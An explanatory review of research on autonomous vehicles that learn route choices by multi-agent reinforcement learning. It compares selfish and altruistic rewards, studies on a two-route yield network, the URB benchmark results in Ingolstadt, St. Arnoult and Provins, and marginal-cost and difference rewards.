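| Network | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small network of 9 cells | Selfish AVs; a controller that simulates the next 4 minutes | Only the trained planner prevents a growing queue |
| Textbook network of 102 cells, 4 origin–destination pairs | Selfish AVs; a method that searches for the best immediate split | Only the trained planner prevents a growing queue |
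| Parallel highway routes in Los Angeles | Selfish AVs; the best possible equilibrium | Nearly as good as the best equilibrium |

The selfish AVs follow the same rule as the human drivers. Both mostly avoided the longest of the three Los Angeles routes until the others were blocked, while the planner used all three. The planner also coped with accidents, which occurred once every 100 minutes on average and took half an hour to clear.

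The results are charts of the number of cars in the network over six simulated hours, averaged over 100 simulations. A percentage saving would mean little, because the queue under selfish routing grows for as long as the simulation runs. The tests used the same human behaviour and demand pattern as training, so the results don't show how the planner would handle drivers who respond differently.

### What shorter gaps between cars contribute

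Unlike the AVs in Csömör, these AVs also follow more closely than human drivers do, keeping one second behind the car in front instead of two. With 60% AVs, a lane can therefore carry about 40% more cars per hour than with human drivers alone.

The AVs' short gaps don't explain the planner's advantage over selfish AVs, which keep the same gaps, but they do give the planner an additional tool. A road's capacity depends on how many of its cars are AVs, so the planner can add capacity where it is most needed by sending AVs there. If AVs drove like humans, routing them would change how much of a road's capacity is used, but not the capacity itself.

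The AVs' short gaps also determine whether the roads can carry the demand. In the test with different numbers of Los Angeles routes, Lazar and colleagues set demand at 95% of the capacity that 60% AVs make possible. When they kept the three-route demand fixed and lowered the AV share to 50% or 40%, demand exceeded capacity, and a queue grew even at the best equilibrium. The queue was only slightly longer under the planner, but it grew much faster under selfish routing. Good routing therefore still helps when demand exceeds capacity, but it can't keep traffic flowing freely.

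### Altruism and the amount of traffic

Davis, Jennings and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Optimization of Vehicle Route Planning*, used SUMO, the simulator behind the Csömör experiment, and also gave each car three routes. But they had no human drivers, and their cars didn't learn by trial and error. Before setting off, the cars exchanged information about their planned routes, and each picked the one with the lowest value of

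(1 − β) × global cost + β × local cost

The global cost measures how unevenly cars are spread over the streets. The local cost is the car's own cost for the route, based on earlier simulated trips. Cars are completely selfish when β is 1 and completely altruistic when it is 0.

In models of Manhattan and Duluth, trips became significantly shorter only when β was exactly 0. In Boulder and Annapolis, there was no clear trend. Even a β of 0.1 made the cars put much more weight on their own costs, because the two costs have different numerical scales. The "social" reward in Csömör has a similar problem.

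Davis and colleagues suspected that the amount of traffic explained the differences between cities, and tested this in the small German town of Eichstätt with 100 to 1,500 cars. Altruistic cars consistently had shorter trips once there were more than 400 to 500 cars, typically by 20 to 40 seconds. With less traffic there is little congestion to relieve, so a detour only lengthens the trip. Spreading cars evenly doesn't necessarily minimise travel time, so aiming directly at travel time might have helped in more cases.

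### What this means for the failure in Csömör

Nobody has published a simulation of Csömör with a central planner, so the largest possible reduction in travel time there is unknown. Judging by the six real networks, it may be only a few per cent. The AVs with the system objective instead made the average trip take 7% longer.

In equilibrium theory this objective can do harm, but the harm in Csömör looks different. Human drivers in the second Braess example gained almost as much time as the AVs lost, whereas in Csömör the AVs lost 39 minutes for every minute that human drivers gained. Human habits were also held fixed for the first 3,000 days after the AVs arrived, so people couldn't cancel out the benefit of a detour by changing routes. AVs that actually minimised total travel time could have done at least as well as the drivers they replaced by taking the same routes. But the reward of the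 AVs trained on this objective improved less steadily than under any other objective.

The learning signal is therefore a more likely cause than the objective. In the equilibrium models, each AV has exact figures for the delay it would cause on each route. Lazar and colleagues' planner controls most of the traffic and gets feedback every minute, and the cars in Eichstätt have access to one another's plans. Each AV in Csömör learned from only one average per day.

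## Ten vehicles learning at once on a two-route network

Selfish AVs don't have the learning problem that probably made the altruistic AVs in Csömör fail, because each one's reward is its own travel time. In a February 2025 position paper, Psarou and colleagues tested whether this reward is enough for AVs to learn on a network small enough to solve by hand. Most of the algorithms they tried still failed once several AVs were learning at the same time.

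### A short road that gives way to a longer one

Every day, 22 drivers make the same trip at the same times and choose between two roads. Road 0 is slightly shorter, but its drivers must yield where it meets road 1. The first two drivers never change roads, which keeps the start of each day's traffic stable.

If everyone takes road 0, road 1 is empty and nobody has to yield, so a driver who switched to road 1 would only have farther to go. If everyone takes road 1, a driver who switched to road 0 would have a shorter drive but would then wait at the junction for a gap in the traffic. Neither switch would save the driver time, so both patterns are user equilibria. The average trip takes 53.1 seconds when everyone takes road 0 and 65.9 seconds, or 24% longer, when everyone takes road 1.

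One sentence in the paper describes the second pattern as the system optimum, but this must be a mistake, because the travel times show that the first pattern is. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same network, also treats the first pattern as the optimum.

The good equilibrium is therefore also the best outcome for the whole group, unlike the equilibrium of the two-road city. A selfish AV and an AV with the system objective should both take road 0 as long as the others do, so if traffic gets worse after AVs replace some of the drivers at the good equilibrium, selfishness isn't the reason. This makes the network a clean test of learning, but it is an unusual network. In the follow-up, Psarou and colleagues note that the equilibrium and the best outcome for the group rarely coincide in complex traffic systems.

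The yield sign makes the test harder because cars that leave after an AV can still delay it, and the AV observes only its own departure time and how many earlier cars took each road. Psarou and colleagues measured these delays in the follow-up by rerunning a day's traffic with one car removed. In one sample, an AV on road 0 lost 21 seconds because of a car on road 1 that had left before it, and 9.6 seconds because of another that left after it and so was missing from its observations.

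### One AV learns quickly, ten do not

Human drivers first make the trip for 200 days and settle into one of the equilibria. On this simple network, a single AV quickly found the best route with every algorithm. That was the route the previous driver took. The AV's mistakes while learning hardly affected the other drivers, since a mistake that delays one of them by 21 seconds adds only a second to the average for all 21.

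In the main experiment, AVs replace ten of the 22 drivers, and the other 12 keep to their road. Each AV is selfish and has only two options. Psarou and colleagues tried seven algorithms:

| Algorithm | How it learns | Did the AVs find the best road? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent Q-learning (IQL) | Each AV estimates the reward of each road with its own network, as in Csömör | No |
| Independent soft actor-critic (ISAC) | Each AV trains one network to choose and another to evaluate the choices, with a bonus for keeping choices varied | No |
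| Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) | Each AV makes choices that turned out well more likely, with a limit on how much its policy changes at a time | Yes |
| Value decomposition networks (VDN) | The AVs train together, and the group's expected reward is the sum of one estimate per AV | No |
| QMIX | As in VDN, but a network combines the estimates, and a higher estimate for one AV can never lower the group's | No |
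| Multi-agent soft actor-critic (MASAC) | As in ISAC, but the evaluation during training uses information from all the AVs | No |
| Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) | As in IPPO, but the evaluation during training uses information from all the AVs | Yes |

Both successful algorithms limit how fast a policy can change. This may help because each AV's environment consists largely of the other AVs, and slower changes in their behaviour are easier to adapt to, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. Sharing information during training doesn't explain which algorithms succeed, since IPPO succeeds without it and three of the algorithms that use it fail.

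Both successful algorithms were also slow. Training lasted 8,000 episodes, or about 22 years of daily commuting (a caption in the paper gives this as "over 20 days", presumably meaning years). The AVs took about 1,000 days, or almost three years, to settle when they started from the bad equilibrium, and much longer when they started from the good one.

The difference probably arises because road 1 is the safer choice for an AV that can't predict what the others will do. A driver on road 1 never has to yield, so the trip takes about the same time whatever the other AVs do. Road 0 is quicker only if few cars use road 1. Early in training, when the AVs choose largely at random, about five of the ten take road 1 each day, and the AVs on road 0 have to wait for them. An AV can then learn that road 0 is slow and switch to road 1, which helps make road 0 slow for the rest.

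When the network starts in the bad equilibrium, finding the best road is also a modest success. While the 12 human drivers stay on road 1, an AV does best for itself by joining them, and the average trip returns to 65.9 seconds. Selfish AVs that learn perfectly on this network therefore preserve whichever equilibrium the human drivers had already reached.

### Who loses time when learning fails

With independent Q-learning, the effect on human drivers depends on the starting equilibrium. From the good equilibrium, their average trip time rises 28%, from 53.1 to 67.9 seconds, which is longer than if everyone had taken the longer road. From the bad equilibrium, their average falls from 65.9 to 61.1 seconds, while the AVs' trips take 80.0 seconds.

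The reversal comes from the yield sign, which gives cars on road 1 priority over cars on road 0. The AVs make much the same mistakes while learning at both equilibria, but the effect on the human drivers differs. At the good equilibrium, the human drivers are on road 0 and have to wait for any AV that strays onto road 1. At the bad equilibrium, they are on road 1, so an AV that tries road 0 has to wait for them and also leaves one fewer car on their road.

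In the bad equilibrium, independent Q-learning saved the 12 remaining human drivers about 1.4 seconds per trip, not the 4.8 seconds found by comparing their average with the starting figure of 65.9 seconds. That figure is the average for all 22 drivers, and these 12 already had shorter trips than the others. They averaged about 62.5 seconds when IPPO or MAPPO returned the AVs to road 1. The ten drivers whom the AVs replaced must then have averaged about 70 seconds, so the AVs' trips became about 10 seconds longer. Over all 22 cars, the average trip lengthened by nearly 4 seconds.

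At the good equilibrium, the same correction raises the 12 human drivers' loss from about 15 to 17 seconds per trip, assuming the same drivers became AVs in both studies. In the follow-up, when the AVs had almost reached the optimum, human drivers averaged about 51 seconds and AVs about 57.

Selfish AVs using the same basic method saved time in Csömör, but perhaps only because they avoided the random mistakes of the simulated human drivers there. The human drivers on the two-route network make no such mistakes, so the AVs can at best match them and will lose time if they fail to learn.

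### How few AVs are enough

Psarou and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer AVs and found that learning began to fail with three to five. As the number grew, the fraction that learned the best road fell until the AVs did about as well as choosing at random. Independent Q-learning and ISAC had this problem with as few as four AVs.

The paper also puts the critical level at about 15% of traffic, but 15% of 22 cars is only three or four. The experiment changes the percentage and the number of AVs together, so it can't show which one matters. If the number matters, a handful of learning AVs at one busy junction could cause trouble even in a city where AVs are rare, but if the percentage matters, it would take far more. The forecasts that Psarou and colleagues cite for 2030 range from 126,000 AVs to a few million for ride-hailing alone, so it's unclear how soon a city might reach 15%.

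### When human drivers change roads too

In another version of the experiment, the human drivers can respond, and each has a 10% chance of switching to the other road. Traffic that starts at the good equilibrium can then easily shift to the bad one, where everyone's trip is longer.

A result from the follow-up helps to explain this. Psarou and colleagues checked all 1,024 ways the ten AVs can divide themselves between the roads while the human drivers stay on road 0. The only equilibrium has every AV on road 0, so the AVs can't get stuck in a bad equilibrium as long as the human drivers don't move. When an algorithm fails from this starting point, at least one AV could always save time by changing roads, but it doesn't learn to.

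Once human drivers also switch routes, the bad equilibrium is possible again. Each driver who leaves road 0 adds to the traffic that the remaining drivers have to yield to, which gives them a reason to leave too. Returning is harder because the first few drivers back on road 0 would face long waits at the junction, so most of the group would have to switch at about the same time.

In the two-road city, human adaptation reduced the harm from a small selfish fleet because drivers spread out when one road became slow. On the yield network, adaptation can make everyone worse off because drivers do best by staying together on the shorter road. The 10% switching probability is a modelling choice. If people switched less often, or only after several slow trips, the good equilibrium might last longer.

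### Training the AVs centrally

A single company could train all ten AVs together, so that they would no longer be separate learners adapting to one another's changing behaviour. Psarou and colleagues found that central training sped up convergence in some cases but didn't reliably help human drivers. When it started from the good equilibrium, the average human travel time was 83.9 seconds, 16 seconds longer than with independent Q-learning.

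The results also include a travel time of 39.5 seconds for centrally trained IPPO, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The average for all 22 drivers can't be lower than the system optimum of 53.1 seconds, so ten cars could average 39.5 seconds only if the other 12 averaged more than 64. The figure is therefore either an error or a sign that some drivers gained at the expense of others, not evidence that central training improves on the optimum.

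Central training also requires collecting the destinations of everyone who travels by AV, which Psarou and colleagues regard as a serious drawback. A company that runs a taxi fleet would already have this information, so the objection applies mainly to privately owned cars or to cooperation between rival companies.

### Practice in a simulator or on real streets

Drivers would not accept 22 years of worse traffic while AVs learned to choose between two roads. If human drivers lost 15 seconds on every trip for that long, each would lose about 33 hours. This is a small loss only because the trip takes less than a minute. The same 28% increase would add more than eight minutes to a half-hour commute, although the experiment gives no reason to expect the same percentage elsewhere.

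Psarou and colleagues argue that developers can't rely entirely on training the AVs in a simulator, where 8,000 days of mistakes would use only computing time. Simulators reproduce the movement of cars fairly well, but no one has an accurate model of how people choose routes or how they would respond to AVs. An AV that performs well among simulated drivers could meet real ones who behave differently. It would then have to keep learning on the road, where its mistakes delay other people and increase emissions. Those people might also change their own routes in ways the simulator didn't predict.

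This argument shows that some learning on real streets may be necessary, but it doesn't show that this would take years. An AV that arrives with a reasonable policy might need only small corrections, and the paper doesn't measure how many. The human delays on the yield network come from AVs that start with no knowledge. A direct test would train AVs with one model of human behaviour, move them into traffic that follows a different model, and count the days until their performance recovered.

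In the follow-up, selfish AVs were still far from the optimum after a few hundred days of training with any of the three algorithms tested. AVs averaged 62 to 66 seconds and human drivers 64 to 70. One of the three was MAPPO, which was also one of the two algorithms that had succeeded in finding the best road in the longer experiment. So even MAPPO would leave people with slower trips for a year or more if it had to learn from scratch on the road.

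Psarou and colleagues consider simulators too inaccurate for training AVs, but their own prediction that learning AVs will disrupt real traffic comes from SUMO and simulated human drivers. They argue that the simplifications strengthen their case, since AVs that fail in a fixed, predictable setting should find an irregular one harder. This is plausible for learning speed but less convincing for the amount of harm, because real drivers vary their routes and departure times, so long lines of cars that all depend on the same junction may be less common.

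### Whether the network exaggerates the problem

One could object that the network is set up for the AVs to do badly, since it has only two roads, a yield sign that magnifies every mistake, and a starting point that the AVs can't improve on. Psarou and colleagues themselves describe it in the follow-up as "deliberately designed" for studying this problem.

They reply that junctions where a shorter road gives way to a longer one exist in many cities, and they list real examples. Psarou (2026), in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarises a revised version of their study that adds random variation in traffic, changing departure times and human drivers who adapt. The AVs on the small network still failed to reach the optimum after extensive training. The revised study also includes the street network of the German city of Ingolstadt,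 where the AVs didn't converge either and travel times remained unstable.

The Ingolstadt result shows that the problem isn't limited to a toy network, but it doesn't show that the same algorithms fail everywhere. In an earlier experiment on part of Ingolstadt, Akman and colleagues replaced 20 of 100 drivers with selfish AVs and found that independent Q-learning earned the highest rewards of the algorithms they compared, although it was among those that failed on the yield network. The best algorithm for one street layout can evidently be a poor choice for another, so a company couldn't show that its AVs are safe to introduce by testing them on a single network.

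Another objection is that the failures reflect the algorithms and their settings rather than anything fundamental about AVs. The task is to choose between two roads, and a fixed rule that each AV keeps taking the previous driver's road would solve it on the first day. ISAC and MASAC add a bonus for varied choices, and if it is too large, it could by itself stop an AV from settling on one road. IPPO's success also shows that separate selfish learners can solve the task.

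Psarou and colleagues argue that AVs learning at the same time will either fail to find good routes or take so long that other drivers suffer in the meantime. They call for algorithms that converge faster and for standard tests to compare them. Their follow-up suggests that the problem can be at least partly solved, because a reward that also penalized each AV for the delay it caused brought the AVs close to the optimum within a few hundred days. Learning is also meant to handle roadworks and changes in demand, whereas a fixed rule would stop working as soon as they made another road better.

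The revised paper, *Collaboration Between the City and the Machine Learning Community is Crucial*, puts less emphasis on the algorithms and more on who should check them. Psarou, Akman and colleagues argue that city authorities should work with researchers to evaluate the routing algorithms car companies propose and to monitor them in use. The yield network gives a practical reason to monitor human travel times as well as AV travel times. A company that looked only at its own cars would notice the failure when traffic starts from the bad equilibrium, because its passengers do most of the waiting. It would have less reason to notice how much of the delay falls on everyone else when traffic starts from the good equilibrium.

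## Learned routing against human drivers in three towns

In URB, Akman and colleagues tested AVs on real street networks, with hundreds of drivers making many different trips. The results are a better guide to a whole town than those from ten learning AVs at one yield sign. After 6,000 days of practice, most of the AVs were slower than the average human driver had been before AVs were introduced. A rule that ignores traffic gave shorter AV trips than any of the four learning algorithms. In Csömör, by contrast, selfish AVs that learned independently saved more than 4% of travel time.

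### The main test

URB contains 29 street networks, each with a list of trips. COeXISTENCE's *OpenURB*, a follow-up that shares much of the same material, includes 25 small areas of the Paris region, with trips from a synthetic model of the people who travel there. The trips are therefore plausible but aren't records of real journeys.

The main test uses Ingolstadt and two small French towns, St. Arnoult and Provins. The towns have between 222 drivers (in St. Arnoult) and 1,035, and AVs replace 40% of them. Even St. Arnoult's road network has 1,289 nodes and 2,011 road segments, according to *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025). As before, each AV chooses from only a few ready-made routes.

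The experiment follows the group's usual sequence. Humans learn for 200 days, then the AVs train for 6,000 days while human habits stay fixed, and 100 test days follow. The experiment tests four algorithms from the yield-sign experiment: independent Q-learning (IQL), IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX.

QMIX combines the AVs' separate route estimates into one prediction of the fleet's reward and uses the error in that prediction to train all the networks together. A higher estimate for one AV can never lower the prediction, so if each AV takes its own highest-rated route, the resulting combination has the highest predicted reward for the fleet. This avoids a search through every combination of routes.

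This restriction matters when one AV's best road depends on another's choice. Suppose two AVs leave together and do best if they take different roads. Road A is then better for the first AV only if the second takes road B. QMIX can learn to send one AV down each road, but it can't represent how the first AV's ranking of the roads reverses when the second switches roads.

All the rewards are based on travel time, but not necessarily that of the same vehicles. QMIX needs one reward for the whole fleet. Akman and colleagues originally described the main test as a collaborative fleet that minimises its average travel time. In the newer description, COeXISTENCE's *Urban Routing Benchmark*, the AVs learn to "minimize their delay", which could mean the fleet's delay or each vehicle's own. Which delay they minimise greatly affects how hard the task is for IQL and IPPO, which train every vehicle separately.

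### Baselines and measures

The algorithms are compared with three baselines. In the human baseline, nobody switches to an AV. In the random baseline, each AV chooses among its routes with equal probability. In the third, each AV always takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads. Transport researchers call this *all-or-nothing* assignment. COeXISTENCE later added a fourth baseline, a centralised method called "greedy".

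The human baseline is the average travel time over the 50 days before the AVs arrive. The *win rate* is the share of runs in which the AVs are faster on average than human drivers. The *cost of training* is meant to capture disruption by adding up how much each driver's travel time differs from its earlier level during the training days.

In the first version of the benchmark, Akman and colleagues ran each algorithm three times and reported the best run. COeXISTENCE has since published averages over five runs, which are a fairer summary. The table gives the AVs' average travel times in minutes.

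| AVs' routing | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All drivers before the AVs | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| IQL | 3.53 | 3.01 | 4.81 |
| IPPO | 3.33 | 2.98 | 4.71 |
| MAPPO | 3.51 | 3.05 | 4.82 |
| QMIX | 3.21 | 3.14 | 4.87 |
| Random | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |
| Fastest empty route | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| Greedy | 3.01 | 2.74 | 4.24 |

IQL did about as well as random choice in all three towns. In the best of its first three runs in St. Arnoult, the AVs still took 3.49 minutes. MAPPO did no better. IPPO closed 44% of the gap between random choice and the fastest empty route in St. Arnoult, but only about a fifth of it in Provins and Ingolstadt.

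Only QMIX beat the human baseline, and only in St. Arnoult. It did so in two of the first three runs and later in four of five. Its average travel time over the five runs is still longer than the human baseline, because results varied widely between runs. The published average and spread are consistent with four runs at about 3.12 minutes and one at about 3.58, the same as random choice. A company that trained its fleet once with QMIX would have had a good chance of getting a policy that beat the human baseline, but some chance of getting one that did no better than random.

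QMIX's results also show how much better an algorithm can look when only the best of three runs is reported. In Ingolstadt, its best early run had a travel time of 4.55 minutes, the shortest of any learning algorithm there, but its average over five runs was 4.87 minutes, the longest.

Longer training may not help much. Akman and colleagues also trained QMIX for 20,000 days, or almost 55 years of daily trips, because it looked the most promising. They report that many of the algorithms ended up only slightly better than random choice and that most stopped learning.

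### Which human drivers did the AVs beat?

Even QMIX's wins in St. Arnoult would probably disappear in a fair comparison. As at the yield sign, the baseline is the average for all drivers, but the AVs replaced only some of them, and those drivers may already have had shorter trips than the rest.

The human travel times suggest that the drivers who became AVs already had shorter trips than the others. In St. Arnoult, the two groups together averaged 3.15 minutes before the AVs arrived. Afterward, the remaining human drivers averaged 3.24 or 3.25 minutes under every learning algorithm and AV baseline. AVs that drove at random and AVs that always took the route that would be fastest on empty roads are unlikely to have delayed everyone else by the same six seconds. The remaining drivers had probably needed about 3.24 minutes all along, in which case the drivers who became AVs must have averaged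 about 3.01 minutes.

That is also the AVs' travel time under the two best baselines. These AVs therefore seem to have only matched the drivers they replaced, and QMIX's better runs were about seven seconds slower. In Provins, the same calculation gives the replaced drivers a travel time of about 2.74 minutes, the same as the greedy fleet's. In Ingolstadt, the two groups seem to have been nearly equal at the start.

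The benchmark's raw records could resolve this question, because they contain individual travel times from before the AVs were introduced. URB's second task avoids the problem because all the drivers in St. Arnoult become AVs, so the averages before and after cover the same trips.

### Did human drivers lose time?

In the conference slides *Urban Routing Benchmark for RL-equipped Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues conclude that the AVs put human drivers at a disadvantage. The averages for St. Arnoult and Provins seem to support this, but most of the increase there probably comes from comparing different groups of drivers.

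Ingolstadt is the better test, and human travel times did not always rise there. In the first version, human drivers averaged 4.18 minutes with IPPO and 4.20 with MAPPO, slightly less than the 4.21 before the AVs were introduced. Over five runs, both averages are 4.21. The average is 4.23 with IQL and 4.24 with QMIX, an increase of one or two seconds. The AVs took half a minute longer than before, but this hardly affected the human drivers.

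The AVs' extra time came largely from driving farther. In St. Arnoult, random routing added 0.10 km to the average trip. Human drivers kept to their habits, so the AVs, which made up 40% of the traffic, must each have driven about 250 metres more. At 26 km/h, that takes 34 seconds, which is the whole difference in travel time between AVs routed at random and AVs that took the route that would be fastest without traffic.

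St. Arnoult had little congestion for a routing policy to avoid, and the same seems true of Provins. This limits what can be learned about objectives from experiments in the two towns. If taking a short route delays nobody, a selfish AV and one with the system objective should both take it, and a malicious AV would have few ways to do harm.

Traffic affects travel times more in Ingolstadt. AVs that always took the route that would be fastest on empty roads drove slightly shorter distances there than the drivers they replaced, but took about ten seconds longer because too many of them used the same roads. The greedy fleet avoided most of that delay.

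The cost of training is harder to interpret. AVs assigned to whichever route would be fastest on empty roads never change their behaviour, so their cost should be close to zero in St. Arnoult, where they matched the earlier travel times. COeXISTENCE lists it as 1.21, almost as high as the 1.44 for IQL, while the greedy fleet, with the same average travel time, has a cost of 0.02. One entry for Ingolstadt is also impossible, because the average for all drivers (0.87) is higher than the averages for both AVs (0.24) and human drivers (0.55). These figures can't be minutes lost per trip. If the figures for IQL and random choice are still comparable, IQL was about twice as disruptive as random choice in Provins and Ingolstadt. That could happen if learning vehicles crowd onto the same route at the same time, while random ones spread out.

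### Why Csömör came out differently

Unlike in Csömör, AVs in the three towns gained nothing over human drivers, and most of them also lost a lot of time.

The way human drivers are modelled can explain the missing gain. Drivers in Csömör often take a slow route at random, and travel times there differ greatly between routes. For one pair of origin and destination, Akman and colleagues list times of 0.78, 2.36 and 2.95 minutes on empty roads. Averaged over the four pairs, the best route takes 1.19 minutes on empty roads. By the logit formula, drivers with a β of −0.5, the middle of the range, would average 1.70 minutes. Congestion narrows this gap, but a driver who consistently takes the best route can still save plenty of time. URB's human drivers always take the route they expect to be fastest, so an AV can gain little by avoiding their mistakes.

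Better human drivers can't explain why the AVs lost time, because an AV that copied its predecessor's usual route would have roughly broken even. The Csömör AVs must have learned something, since choosing routes at random would have taken 1.93 minutes on empty roads, 14% longer than the human drivers took. IQL learned almost nothing in St. Arnoult, although it is the same basic method as in Csömör.

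The published results rule out some of the possible reasons or make them unlikely:

- **Too many learners.** Csömör had 377 AVs, and St. Arnoult had about 90.
- **Too little training.** The AVs had 5,000 days in Csömör and 6,000 in URB.
- **Routes that are too similar.** Choosing at random instead of taking the best route costs about 45 seconds in Csömör and 34 in St. Arnoult. The difference is probably too small to explain why one group learned and the other didn't.
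- **Too little information about traffic.** In St. Arnoult and Provins, an AV could do well by taking the same route every day, whatever it observed.

The last point assumes that each AV has its own network. If several AVs share one, the network needs input that identifies the trip, because the first route option might be a short cut for one car and a long detour for another. RouteRL's optional departure time would help distinguish the cars.

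That leaves the reward and the details of training. If the IQL vehicles in URB received the fleet's average travel time, they faced the same problem as Csömör's altruistic AVs. By the rough calculation used for those AVs, each vehicle in St. Arnoult would need about 700 trips on every route to measure a one-minute difference, or about 3,300 with the largest fleet, whereas a selfish AV would need eight. In their slides, Akman and colleagues list credit assignment among the open problems, along with large populations and restricted information.

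Training details could matter just as much. An exploration schedule or learning rate different from those used in Csömör might have stopped the URB vehicles from settling on good routes. Even within URB, IQL and IPPO each have two implementations. The most direct test would be to run the Csömör learner in St. Arnoult with its selfish reward and original settings. If it found the fastest empty routes, the poor URB results would reflect the settings more than learning AVs in general.

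### Later attempts

Akman and colleagues conclude in their published abstract that learning algorithms "rarely outperformed humans". In the October 2026 paper on social awareness, however, Psarou and colleagues returned to Ingolstadt and Provins, and their AVs had shorter average trips than the human drivers around them, even with a purely selfish reward.

At least three things had changed. Human drivers now chose routes at random, with probabilities based on what they had learned, as in Csömör, instead of always taking the route they expected to be fastest. The AVs observed estimated travel times for each route, as well as their own origin, destination and departure time. They also trained for 10,000 days instead of 6,000. Better results than URB's are therefore possible in these towns, but it is unclear which change produced the improvement.

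Comparing the AVs with the remaining human drivers can also be misleading. If AVs replaced the same drivers in Provins as in URB, they would have arrived about six seconds sooner than the remaining humans just by matching the travel times of the drivers they replaced.

URB already has an option for human drivers who choose routes by probability, so researchers could repeat the main test with only that setting changed. It would also be useful to let human drivers respond to the AVs, which the main test doesn't allow, and to try a different selection of AVs. The human baseline is identical in all five runs for each town, which suggests that only the learning varied. If so, the small spread for algorithms such as IPPO doesn't indicate how other drivers or trips would fare.

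OpenURB also removes the simplification that the number of AVs is fixed. Drivers can switch between driving themselves and using an AV during the experiment, and in one version the chance of switching depends on which group has the shorter trips. In that version, a policy trained for a 40% AV share would have to work at whatever share its own performance produces.

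## Charging each vehicle for the delay it causes

A selfish AV's reward leaves out the delay the AV causes to other people. A reward based on everyone's average travel time includes that delay, but makes it hard to distinguish from the effects of hundreds of other choices. The *marginal cost* reward measures the delay separately for each AV and subtracts it. The charge is a lower reward in training, not a payment, and the AV should learn to avoid delaying others.

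The Jagiellonian group has tested this charge in two studies. On the yield network, it sped up learning. In Ingolstadt, it removed about a third of the extra travel time that selfish AVs caused human drivers, but a heavier charge made traffic slower overall.

### Replaying the day without one car

After each simulated day, the simulator runs the day again with one AV missing. All the other vehicles leave when they did before and take the same routes. The AV's marginal cost is the total time the others save because it is gone. The simulator repeats this for every AV, so a day with 400 AVs needs 400 additional runs. The reward is then

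r = −(e + βm)

where e is the AV's own travel time, m is its marginal cost, and β sets how heavily the charge counts. An AV with a β of 0 is selfish.

Suppose an AV shares the roads with two other cars and can take a short road or a detour. All times are in minutes.

| | AV on the short road | AV on the detour | AV absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AV's trip | 10 | 12 | – |
| Second car's trip | 12 | 11 | 11 |
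| Third car's trip | 15 | 12.5 | 12 |
| Total | 37 | 35.5 | 23 |
| Marginal cost | 4 | 0.5 | – |
| Reward, β = 0 | −10 | −12 | – |
| Reward, β = 0.1 | −10.4 | −12.05 | – |
| Reward, β = 1 | −14 | −12.5 | – |

On the short road, the AV delays the second car by 1 minute and the third by 3, so its marginal cost is 4 minutes. The detour takes the AV 2 minutes longer but saves the other two cars a total of 3.5 minutes. The AV takes the detour if its β is above 2/3.5, or about 0.57, so it does with a β of 1 but not with a β of 0.1.

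With β = 1, the detour raises the AV's reward by 1.5 and lowers total travel time by the same 1.5 minutes. This always happens. Let T be the total travel time of all vehicles, including the AV, and let T₀ be the total for the others when the AV is absent. The marginal cost is the others' total with the AV present minus their total without it, or (T − e) − T₀. Substituting this into the reward gives

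r = −e − (T − e − T₀) = T₀ − T

The AV's own travel time cancels out. T₀ describes traffic without the AV, so it doesn't depend on which route the AV takes. So if one AV switches routes while the others keep to theirs, its reward rises exactly when total travel time falls, and by the same amount.

With a smaller β, a minute of someone else's time counts β times as much as a minute of the AV's own. An AV with a β of 0.1 will take a minute longer if that saves other people more than ten minutes in total. This gives other drivers about 20 times as much weight as the "social" reward in Csömör does.

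The calculation keeps the other vehicles' routes fixed in the rerun, even though an AV that leaves later may see the traffic and choose a different route, and human drivers may change their routes in the following weeks.

### Earlier difference rewards

With β = 1, the marginal cost reward is a difference reward, which addresses the credit assignment problem that the Csömör rewards left unsolved. Tumer, Welch and Agogino (2008), in *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion*, explain why it helps to compare results with and without the agent. A good reward should rise whenever the system improves and respond clearly to the agent's own action. These two properties usually conflict, because a reward that covers the whole system also reflects what all the other agents did.

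The comparison removes much of this noise. If a queue elsewhere in town makes 50 people late, they are late both on the original day and in the rerun, so their lost time cancels out. The same queue would have lowered an altruistic AV's reward in Csömör whichever route it took.

In earlier experiments, reported in *Agent Reward Shaping for Alleviating Traffic Congestion* (Tumer and Agogino, 2006), agents learned when drivers should leave and which routes they should take. The agents reached 93–96% of the best possible performance when their rewards were aligned with the system's goal and easy to learn from. They reached 63–68% when rewarded for the whole system's result, barely better than the 62–64% from random choices, and 48–72% with purely local rewards.

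In the 2008 experiment, each of 1,000 drivers picks one of nine departure times on a single road that can handle 250 cars per time slot. Drivers who learn from the city's overall result still choose almost at random after 400 days of training. Drivers who learn only from the conditions in their own slot improve for about 70 days, then crowd into the most popular slots and make traffic worse again. Drivers who learn from the difference reward quickly come close to the best distribution across slots.

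In another version, all 1,000 drivers want to arrive in the same slot. They reach about 75–80% of the best possible punctuality when they learn from their own punctuality, and about 90% when they learn from an estimated difference reward. Even by their own selfish measure, then, drivers do better on average when they also consider the delay they cause. But Tumer and colleagues note that an individual driver could still gain by ignoring the advice.

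These results support the explanation that noise in the average kept the altruistic AVs in Csömör from learning, but the models are much simpler than Csömör, and every driver in them learns.

In *Individual versus Difference Rewards on Reinforcement Learning for Route Choice*, Grunitzki, Ramos and Bazzan (2014) compared drivers who learned from their own travel times with drivers who learned from a difference reward. Total travel time was lower with the difference reward.

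When a formula gives the travel time on each road, a vehicle can calculate its charge without a rerun. In *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice* (2020), Ramos, da Silva and colleagues multiply the vehicle's own delay on each road by the exponent in the formula. For road A of the two-road city at user equilibrium, this gives 2 × 11.4 minutes, which matches the delay of almost 23 minutes calculated earlier.

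Ramos and colleagues prove that drivers who learn from their travel time plus this charge eventually reach the system optimum if they explore less and less over time. In their tests on realistic networks, congestion fell by 9.1% on average. Unlike difference rewards, the method doesn't need a central authority that knows everyone's trips, a requirement that Ramos and colleagues consider unrealistic.

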